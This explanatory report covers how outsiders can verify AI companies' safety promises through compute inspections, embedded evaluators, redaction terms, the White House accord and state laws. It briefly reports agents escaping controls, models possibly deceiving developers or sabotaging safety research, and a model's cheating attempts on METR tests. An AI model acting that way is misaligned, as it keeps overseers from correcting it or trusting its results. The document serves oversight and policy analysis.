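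Random checks can work well even if they cover only a small share of a company's computing. Suppose a company secretly uses 5 percent of its chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) for training. If an inspector checks 60 chip-hours at random and always recognises hidden training in the ones checked, the chance of catching the company at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If the secret training takes only 0.5 percent of the chip-hours, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and the inspector would need about 600 checks to bring it back to 95 percent.

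The scheme also has practical difficulties. Repeating a computation requires access to the model's weights, which companies and governments are trying hard to keep from outsiders, so the inspector would have to work on machines that the company controls or that both sides trust. Large computations don't always give exactly the same result when repeated, so the inspector must allow for small differences without leaving room for cheating. A halt to large runs also would not stop people from inventing better methods on smaller ones, which is why Anthropic's delay had so little benefit in Lifland's model.

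The calculation also assumes that the inspector knows about every data centre. If a party trained its model at an undeclared site, no number of checks at declared sites would detect it. Countries that wanted to rely on each other's pauses would therefore also have to track where advanced chips go after they leave the factory, including the many already sold.

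## What can evaluators and auditors inside a company confirm?

An assessor inside an AI company can read the test logs, training schedules and internal messages that outsiders never see. What the assessor can confirm depends on whether the job is to test a model, review the developer's argument about its risks, or audit the company's compliance with its safety framework.

| Job | Did the model cross the threshold? | Did the developer redefine the threshold or the promise? | Did the developer do what it promised? |
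|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Can show a crossing, but can rarely rule one out | No | Only where a test can show it, such as whether the model refuses |
| Reviewing the developer's argument | Can show whether the evidence supports the determination | Sometimes, if private documents show how the developer reads its own wording | Rarely |
| Auditing compliance | Can show whether the developer followed its procedure for deciding, but not whether it decided correctly | Yes, if the auditor sees internal guidance as well as the published versions | Yes, for duties that have fallen due |

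METR mainly tested GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas it examined the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. For the February 2026 report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier pilot, METR also interviewed key employees. A reviewer with this material can find that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, as METR did in February, but learns little about whether the company kept its promises.

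An audit might have caught a lapse that testing could not, such as the missing weapons filters on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used. An auditor could have asked for a list of every platform running Claude Opus 4 and checked the settings on some of them. If the filters had been off on one of 20 platforms, checking five at random would have given a 25 percent chance of finding it.

### How a compliance review works

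*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could audit a company against its own framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every compliance review.

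The reviewer first lists the framework's commitments. The company, or a firm it hires, then turns each one into an objective and a set of controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that someone can check. In the paper's mock example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer marks each control "yes" or "no".

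The reviewer tests a random sample of the controls. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company plans to govern itself, and internal reports and approval emails show whether it has set up the procedures. The reviewer needs staff interviews, system logs and test results to learn what happens in practice, and these are also the most sensitive sources.

The table applies these steps to two promises at an imaginary company that has released 12 models, none of which has reached the company's highest danger level.

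| Step | "We will test every model before release" | "We will halt training if a model reaches the highest level" |
|---|---|---|
| List the commitment | Settle whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff | Settle what counts as a halt and who orders it |
| Turn it into controls | The release software blocks any model without a signed test report | A named person can stop a training run, and staff have rehearsed stopping one |
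| Gather evidence | Compare the date of each test report with the first customer's access, and interview the testers | Read the procedure, watch a rehearsal, and ask engineers whose order they would obey |
| Grade | Kept for 11 models, with one tested three days late, so "partially compliant" | "Ready" or "not ready" |
| Publish | The grade and the late test | The grade, and the fact that the promise has not fallen due |

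The first row can decide the result. If "release" excludes use by staff, the company could pass while its employees work with an untested model. The grading scale matters too, because the same late test would fail the company if grading were pass-or-fail.

A reviewer can audit only a company's preparations for keeping its promise to halt. A rehearsal shows that the company is able to stop a training run, but not that its chief executive would give the order if the run were producing the company's most valuable model yet. A failed audit would be more informative than a passed one, because a company that has given nobody the authority to stop a run is unlikely to stop one quickly.

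Reviewers could spend less by skipping the controls and checking the company directly against the wording of its framework. But Homewood and colleagues warn that a commitment can be so vague that almost anything a company does satisfies it, which turns the check into a box-ticking exercise. They suggest that reviewers at least report which commitments need firmer definitions.

Outsiders may learn little from the result. Even the most comprehensive of the paper's three approaches would involve publishing only a summary and sharing the details privately with selected stakeholders. The international association that reviews nuclear power plants keeps its results confidential, although a plant may announce that a review took place.

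### Who is inside the companies now?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give such evaluators desks, badges and company laptops at Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Their permissions would be "mostly comparable" to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI.

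Anthropic announced its first embedded team, from METR, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is on the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access.

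OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Company | Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
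| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Tests models and whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with narrower access and publication rights than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Cannot freely publish what employees say |
| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run, though METR had proposed a broad survey |
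| OpenAI | Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's assessors can see model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. They still have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four organisations had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two really seemed able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers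 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Under Apollo's terms, if OpenAI has not approved the engineer in advance, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with the engineer. Apollo can then publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it another way, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

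OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Requiring confirmation keeps office rumours out of a published report, but it also means that employees who raise a problem can expect their employer to hear about it. Homewood and colleagues say that staff withhold information from reviewers partly because they fear retaliation, and recommend private interviews that protect employees' anonymity. Anthropic's approach is closer to that advice. It encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

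Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. All three criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and said the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with assessors.

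Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three test models or safeguards or study how models work, and the fourth, by Transluce, examines the company's tests. OpenAI and Transluce hope to do a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, that would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would come closer to an audit of OpenAI's promises.

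METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic was separate from the work of its embedded team, although the two overlapped in October and METR published the assessment three weeks after Anthropic announced the team. McCandlish wrote that the assessment "began well before and is separate from" the embedding, ETV Bharat reported. The assessment's unusually heavy redactions therefore do not show how much the embedded team will be able to publish.

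### Who pays, and who can end it?

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to NDTV. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need an AI company's money to keep operating. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

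The companies control the laptops, badges and permissions, and they offered this access voluntarily. Either could narrow an arrangement or decline to renew it. OpenAI's assessments with Apollo and Transluce will end within months unless the company agrees to more. Amodei has proposed that legislation on advanced AI include embedded evaluators. Such a law could take that choice away from the companies.

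### What may a company remove from the report?

A redaction right lets a developer remove non-public information from an outside assessor's report. Its terms have varied widely within a few months, even for METR.

The most restrictive recent example is the pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose any removals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

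For the research-acceleration assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. But METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR used that right to report that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and to list which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss.

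Suppose a company removes from an otherwise reassuring report the one test result that points to danger. Under the terms of the OpenAI pilot, readers would see a reassuring summary and have no reason to doubt it. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, readers still would not see the result, but METR could warn them that the company had removed something important. The right to give this warning is also useful when a company removes nothing important, because readers can take the assessor's silence about redactions as a good sign.

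Describing redactions to readers has limits. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect. Readers who know that evidence is missing still can't tell whether the assessor interpreted it correctly.

METR's embedded team has better terms, because Anthropic cannot veto its findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover. UA.News gives customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as examples of what can be redacted. The value of these terms will depend heavily on whether Anthropic also treats evidence about the speed of its research as redactable, since it removed that kind of material from the November assessment.

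Before agreeing to these terms, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's account of an October Reuters report. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four layers, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agrees to:

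- implement "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking other systems;
- empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems;
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
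- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

The accord therefore extends outside assessment, at least on paper, to four large companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not require them to embed outside assessors. None of its four layers mentions safety frameworks, capability thresholds or pauses, and none requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

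The phrase "as intended" also lets the company set much of the standard. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic's monitor was sampling the intended 0.2 percent of the traffic where the cyber incidents later came to light, without asking whether 0.2 percent was enough.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks who will decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether passing an audit would protect the company from legal action. Cato thinks the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. That would give the accord more force than "voluntary" suggests, but the text does not settle whether the agency could do so.

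OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord, which calls for much less than the employee-like access Altman promised.

### Can an assessor be independent of the company that lets it in?

Companies choose their assessors under both the accord and their own programmes. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors can review large clients too favourably because they want to keep them, and that small audit firms may feel this pressure more because one client supplies so much of their income. They also give the main counterargument, that companies usually want an auditor with a good reputation, and an auditor that approves everything will lose that reputation. Cato sees the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing.

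Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than most firms could. But any organisation that needs access to unreleased models for its work depends on the companies that have them. If it publishes a harsh report, its next request for access may take longer.

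Some evidence suggests that METR has resisted this pressure. It published criticism of Anthropic's August risk report while six METR staff had Anthropic laptops and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. An assessor mainly concerned with staying welcome would probably have been gentler. Readers still can't know whether METR softened or left out any criticisms.

Because of the redactions, readers also have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. The redactions are therefore a more serious problem than they would be if the evidence were clear, because other experts might reach a different conclusion from the same material.

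Anthropic's reply, that the evidence would help its rivals go faster, is a good argument for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding results, because a rival that learns how much faster a company has become does not learn how it did so. It is also not a reason to keep the evidence from a second assessor who has agreed to the same secrecy. Several assessors who reached their conclusions separately would give the public a better basis for judgment, even if none of them could publish the evidence.

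More assessors would also mean more ways for secrets to leak. In one case that Homewood and colleagues describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key from METR to models that were already public and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have a reason to restrict what assessors can take away, but not to stop them from saying that something is missing.

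### Too few people who can do the work

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm as possible reviewers, and none scored high on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. The four largest accounting firms know how to audit but have little experience with the most advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR have the AI expertise but little experience of compliance reviews. The paper suggests combining the two, which would fill the gaps but cost more and could make it less clear who is responsible for the result. One of the paper's fourteen authors is affiliated with METR, though the paper acknowledges what evaluation organisations lack.

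Anthropic compared its arrangement to the way regulators station examiners permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each embedded evaluator. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and leave some areas unexamined.

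Six people could still audit a few important promises well. They could check whether Anthropic ran its filters everywhere it said it would, or compare a delayed training run's original start date with its actual one. These checks would not support a general claim that the company keeps its promises, so readers would have reason to doubt such a claim.

AI companies also need the same few experts. METR is embedded at Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Anthropic also planned to have METR review its security incidents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If METR's methods tend to miss some kind of misbehaviour, both companies could receive the same false reassurance. Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, and METR has money to hire, but neither the talks nor the money can quickly produce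 more people who understand both how these models are trained and how to audit a company.

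## What do laws oblige developers to reveal?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their outside evaluators and can stop doing so, but a developer can't withdraw from a legal duty so easily. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), and the state can now fine a large AI developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that are not yet in force.

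All three laws apply their main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table compares them, using the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025); the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

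| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Publish and justify material changes | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Report determinations | Public summary of risk assessments at release; confidential summaries for internal use | Same as California | Same as California |
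| Follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about risk or compliance | Yes, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Same as California | Same as California |
| Accept an outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No such section | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

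The fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The cost of a serious breach would also depend on how a court counts violations. A model used for 30 days without a promised safeguard might count as one violation or as 30.

### What reaches the public, and what only officials see

None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the public as soon as it determines that a model has crossed a threshold. The public summary is due by the time the developer releases the model. Under that duty alone, OpenAI had until 3 September 2026, when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, to publish its assessment. Its warning of 7 August and its announcement of 1 September both came earlier than the law required.

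If the developer never releases the model, the public may get no information about it. SB 53 requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and are exempt from public-records requests.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some of the companies' own triggers. It covers models that give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape control. The danger must also be large enough to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition does not list faster AI research, so Anthropic could argue that it has to report meeting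 its research threshold only to the extent that doing so leads to one of the listed dangers.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Crossing a threshold is not such an incident, and a model's escape from control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

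Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can at least learn that something is missing, whereas the assessors in OpenAI's summer pilot had no right to tell them so.

The European Union relies more on officials. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 percent of a year's revenue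 would be about $2 billion, or about 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

A voluntary code of practice adds the details. A developer that signs it agrees to write and follow a safety framework, record any changes to it and the reasons for them, and give the AI Office the framework and a report on each model. The code also calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions, and forbids retaliation against workers who take information to the authorities. But signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to check promises that outside researchers cannot.

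### The developer still writes the promise

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" make a voluntary promise enforceable. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

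The law gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a developer that makes a clear promise is easier to penalise. For example, one developer might write that it will halt training if a model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided, while another writes that it will "consider appropriate measures". If both train such a model and continue, the first has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, whereas the second can decide that no measures are appropriate and owe nothing.

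A few provisions narrow this gap. New York's act requires detail, which might rule out the emptiest wording. The state's new AI office can make rules to implement the act, explicitly including additional reporting requirements, but it is less clear that it could demand stronger safeguards. A separate New York bill from May 2026, printed by the State Senate, would set minimum standards for frameworks.

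The duty to justify changes makes it harder for developers to weaken their commitments quietly, but it applies only after the change. Suppose a developer relaxes a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March that the old text would have held back, and publishes the new text with its reasons on 31 March. The developer would meet the 30-day deadline, but critics would learn of the change only after the release. SB 53 has no explicit rule on which version applied on 2 March.

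A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. It may not have changed the legal framework when it dropped the pause promise from the voluntary policy two months later. SB 53 still applies to promises in the voluntary policy, because it forbids developers from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. But misleading the public about a promise is a separate offence from breaking it, and is harder to prove.

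### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level, but was activating the associated safeguards.

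The dispute was about whether the safeguards had to include the framework's protections against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving developers or sabotaging safety research, during large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks edits to company policies, argued that the High rating was enough to require these protections. According to Fortune (2026), it alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards in place.

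OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, saying the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card.

The text supports both readings, because the framework mentions autonomy when it explains the danger but not when it imposes the duty. Even OpenAI's reading exempts the model only if it lacked long-range autonomy, and the same system card advertised a model that could "take on long-running tasks" involving research and complex execution. That makes it harder to dismiss the question of whether the model could work undirected, though it isn't proof, since the card also described users steering the model as it worked.

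Although the framework, the release and the High rating were all public, outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI had kept its promise, because there was no agreed reading of the duty and they could not see which safeguards protected the model inside the company. OpenAI published its clarification in the document that accompanied the release. If a clarification is not a "material modification", SB 53 does not require the company to publish a revised framework or justify the change, so a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day the duty falls due.

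The good-faith exception in SB 53 protects OpenAI if it reasonably and honestly states that it has complied, even if the statement turns out to be wrong. The exception doesn't cover the failure to comply, which is a separate violation. A court that agreed with the Midas Project's reading could therefore fine OpenAI for the missing safeguards even if it accepted that the company had sincerely believed it didn't need them.

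No court has had the chance to rule on this dispute. Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the Midas Project could only complain, and no official decision on its complaint appears to be public. The dispute resumed in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, when experts told Fortune they doubted OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

### Audits and employees

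An auditor with access to the company could have resolved at least the factual part of that dispute. Illinois is the first state to require such an auditor. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley describes the change as a move from transparency to verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

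The auditor must check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that requires it to follow its own framework. This makes the audit a compliance review of the kind Homewood and colleagues proposed. To protect the auditor's independence, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law and access to anything else the audit reasonably requires. The developer can, however, require the work to be done on its premises and restrict note-taking.

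Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials receive the redacted copy too, so they may be no better able than the public to judge what the developer removed. As with any compliance review, a developer that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would probably pass.

Employees can reveal a breach sooner than an annual audit can. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to act on it. A company that breaks its framework violates the law, so a safety team member who knew that a promised halt had never happened could report it. If the company then dismissed her and she showed that the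 report had contributed to its decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who makes one. Illinois has similar protections. New York's RAISE Act has none, although other employment laws may apply there.

The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 does not cover engineers outside the safety team, so one who noticed that a promised halt had not happened would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Journalists and outside evaluators are not among the protected recipients, so SB 53's protection would not cover an employee who told METR or Apollo Research about a breach. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary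 of the information in anonymised, combined form.

### What consumer and securities law add

California's first lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety practices uses laws older than SB 53. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. In the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still form part of such a case.

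The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had removed their safeguards and had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. The claim does not depend on how OpenAI's framework is interpreted, because consumer-protection law applies to a blog post or an interview as much as to a formal policy. California courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, not whether the company intended it to. Federal law similarly lets the Federal Trade Commission act against deceptive business claims.

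The suit also seeks remedies beyond the fines that SB 53 provides for. California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has tested the allegations.

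In principle, an investigation can force a company to disclose information it would not volunteer. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The state's complaint accuses the company of answering with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena power had trouble learning more than the public could.

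Deception law works best on claims about the present, such as "we monitor every test". A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it sincerely and later changed its mind. It is even harder to challenge if the company called its plans "not hard commitments", as Anthropic did with its published safety goals.

Securities law has already prompted one disclosure that the state laws might not have. In its filing for investors, Anthropic said that it had met its research threshold. Investors can sue over a false registration document without proving intent, but for later statements, such as a chief executive's essay, they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

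These rules protect people who lose money on shares. If a company broke a promise to pause and its share price rose, investors would have no losses to recover, whatever the danger to everyone else. A developer can also protect itself by warning investors that it may revise its safety policy at any time. Because the warning would be true, investors would have little to sue over if the developer later revised the policy.

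### What the courts have yet to decide

California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 against a developer for breaking its framework or misstating its compliance. The state's attorney general said in October that his office was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how a judge would read an ambiguous clause, or whether a promise to keep risk "sufficiently" low is specific enough for a company to violate.

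The state laws may not last in their current form either. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes. An executive order cannot override a state statute, but Congress could pass a law that does, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois does not require developers to hire their first auditors until 2028, so Congress has more than a year to act before anyone reads an audit report.

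## What would make a commitment checkable before its trigger is reached?

Fines for violating a safety framework do little if the framework is too vague to violate. Six changes to how developers write their promises would give outsiders something to check before a dangerous model exists, and most of these changes need no new law. Each has drawbacks, and a determined developer could probably get around any one of them.

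### Fix the test, and let someone else rule on the result

A developer could publish a dated statement of which test it will use, what score counts as crossing the threshold, the number of attempts, and how it will treat cheating and statistical error. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, it could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the test file. Anyone who sees the file later can repeat the computation, and if the developer has changed even one question, the strings won't match. Outsiders could then debate the threshold years before a model reaches it, and would know if the developer changed it.

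*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the LessWrong forum, shows how much detail a checkable promise needs. It criticises OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement as too permissive, impossible to measure and leaving OpenAI a way out. It proposes instead a halt once a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, or about 330 working hours. That figure is well inside the confidence interval METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol when it discarded the model's cheating attempts, so the promise would also need a rule for handling uncertainty.

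A developer can get round a fixed test by choosing one that its models will fail, or by making little effort to get their best performance. The main drawback of fixing a test is that tests go out of date, as two of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests did with Astra. The promise could let a developer replace a test if it runs the old and new tests on the same model and publishes both results.

The post also calls for an independent body to judge whether a model has crossed the limit. Outsiders could see beforehand who would decide, on what terms, and how that body had ruled on earlier models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would partly meet this proposal. According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article advocating changes to the bill, the largest developers would have to hire licensed assessors. The assessors would judge whether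 a company's framework, if followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk acceptable. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether the company followed its framework.

A developer could still look for a lenient assessor or hand over a model late. The main concern in the newsletter is a shortage of assessors, which could stop a new company from releasing anything, much as a ban would. It therefore matters whether a developer can release a model when the assessor is late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models. The proposal would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Making developers wait for CAISI to finish would let an understaffed agency block a safe model indefinitely.

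### Show the distance, and rehearse the stop

A developer could also publish its best score on each test every quarter, next to the cut-off. If its scores on one test over three quarters were 0.35, 0.44 and 0.53 against a cut-off of 0.60, an outsider would expect a crossing next quarter and could ask now whether the safeguards were ready. Reporting only "not crossed" each quarter would give no such warning. METR (2026) points out, in a note on measuring AI research ability, that telling two models apart takes fewer observations with continuous scores than with pass-or-fail results.

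The developer could leave its unreleased models out of the series, which would defeat much of the purpose. Publishing an honest series hurts the developer commercially because rivals learn how far ahead it is. The series can also falsely reassure readers, since some abilities appear suddenly.

Early safeguards are some evidence that a company will keep its promise, and rehearsing a pause would provide more. The company could let an outside observer choose a large training run and the day it must stop, then publish how long the stop took and what kept running. The observer should make both choices because the company could otherwise prepare by moving its important work elsewhere. If the run uses 100,000 chips and a chip costs $2 an hour, a day's halt costs about $4.8 million.

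### Delay the weakening, and start the response by default

State laws let a developer publish and justify a change up to 30 days after making it. A notice period would instead require the developer to publish a weaker rule, say, 90 days before it applies, while a stricter one could apply at once.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 under it on 22 May. If Anthropic had been required to give 90 days' notice, the narrower standard would not have applied until 12 August, and Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the release, or openly break its promise. A developer could try to avoid the notice period by calling a change a clarification, so the period would have to cover clarifications that reduce a duty. But a company that finds a real mistake in its policy would then have to wait three months to correct it, and Karnofsky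 would object that this is too much friction.

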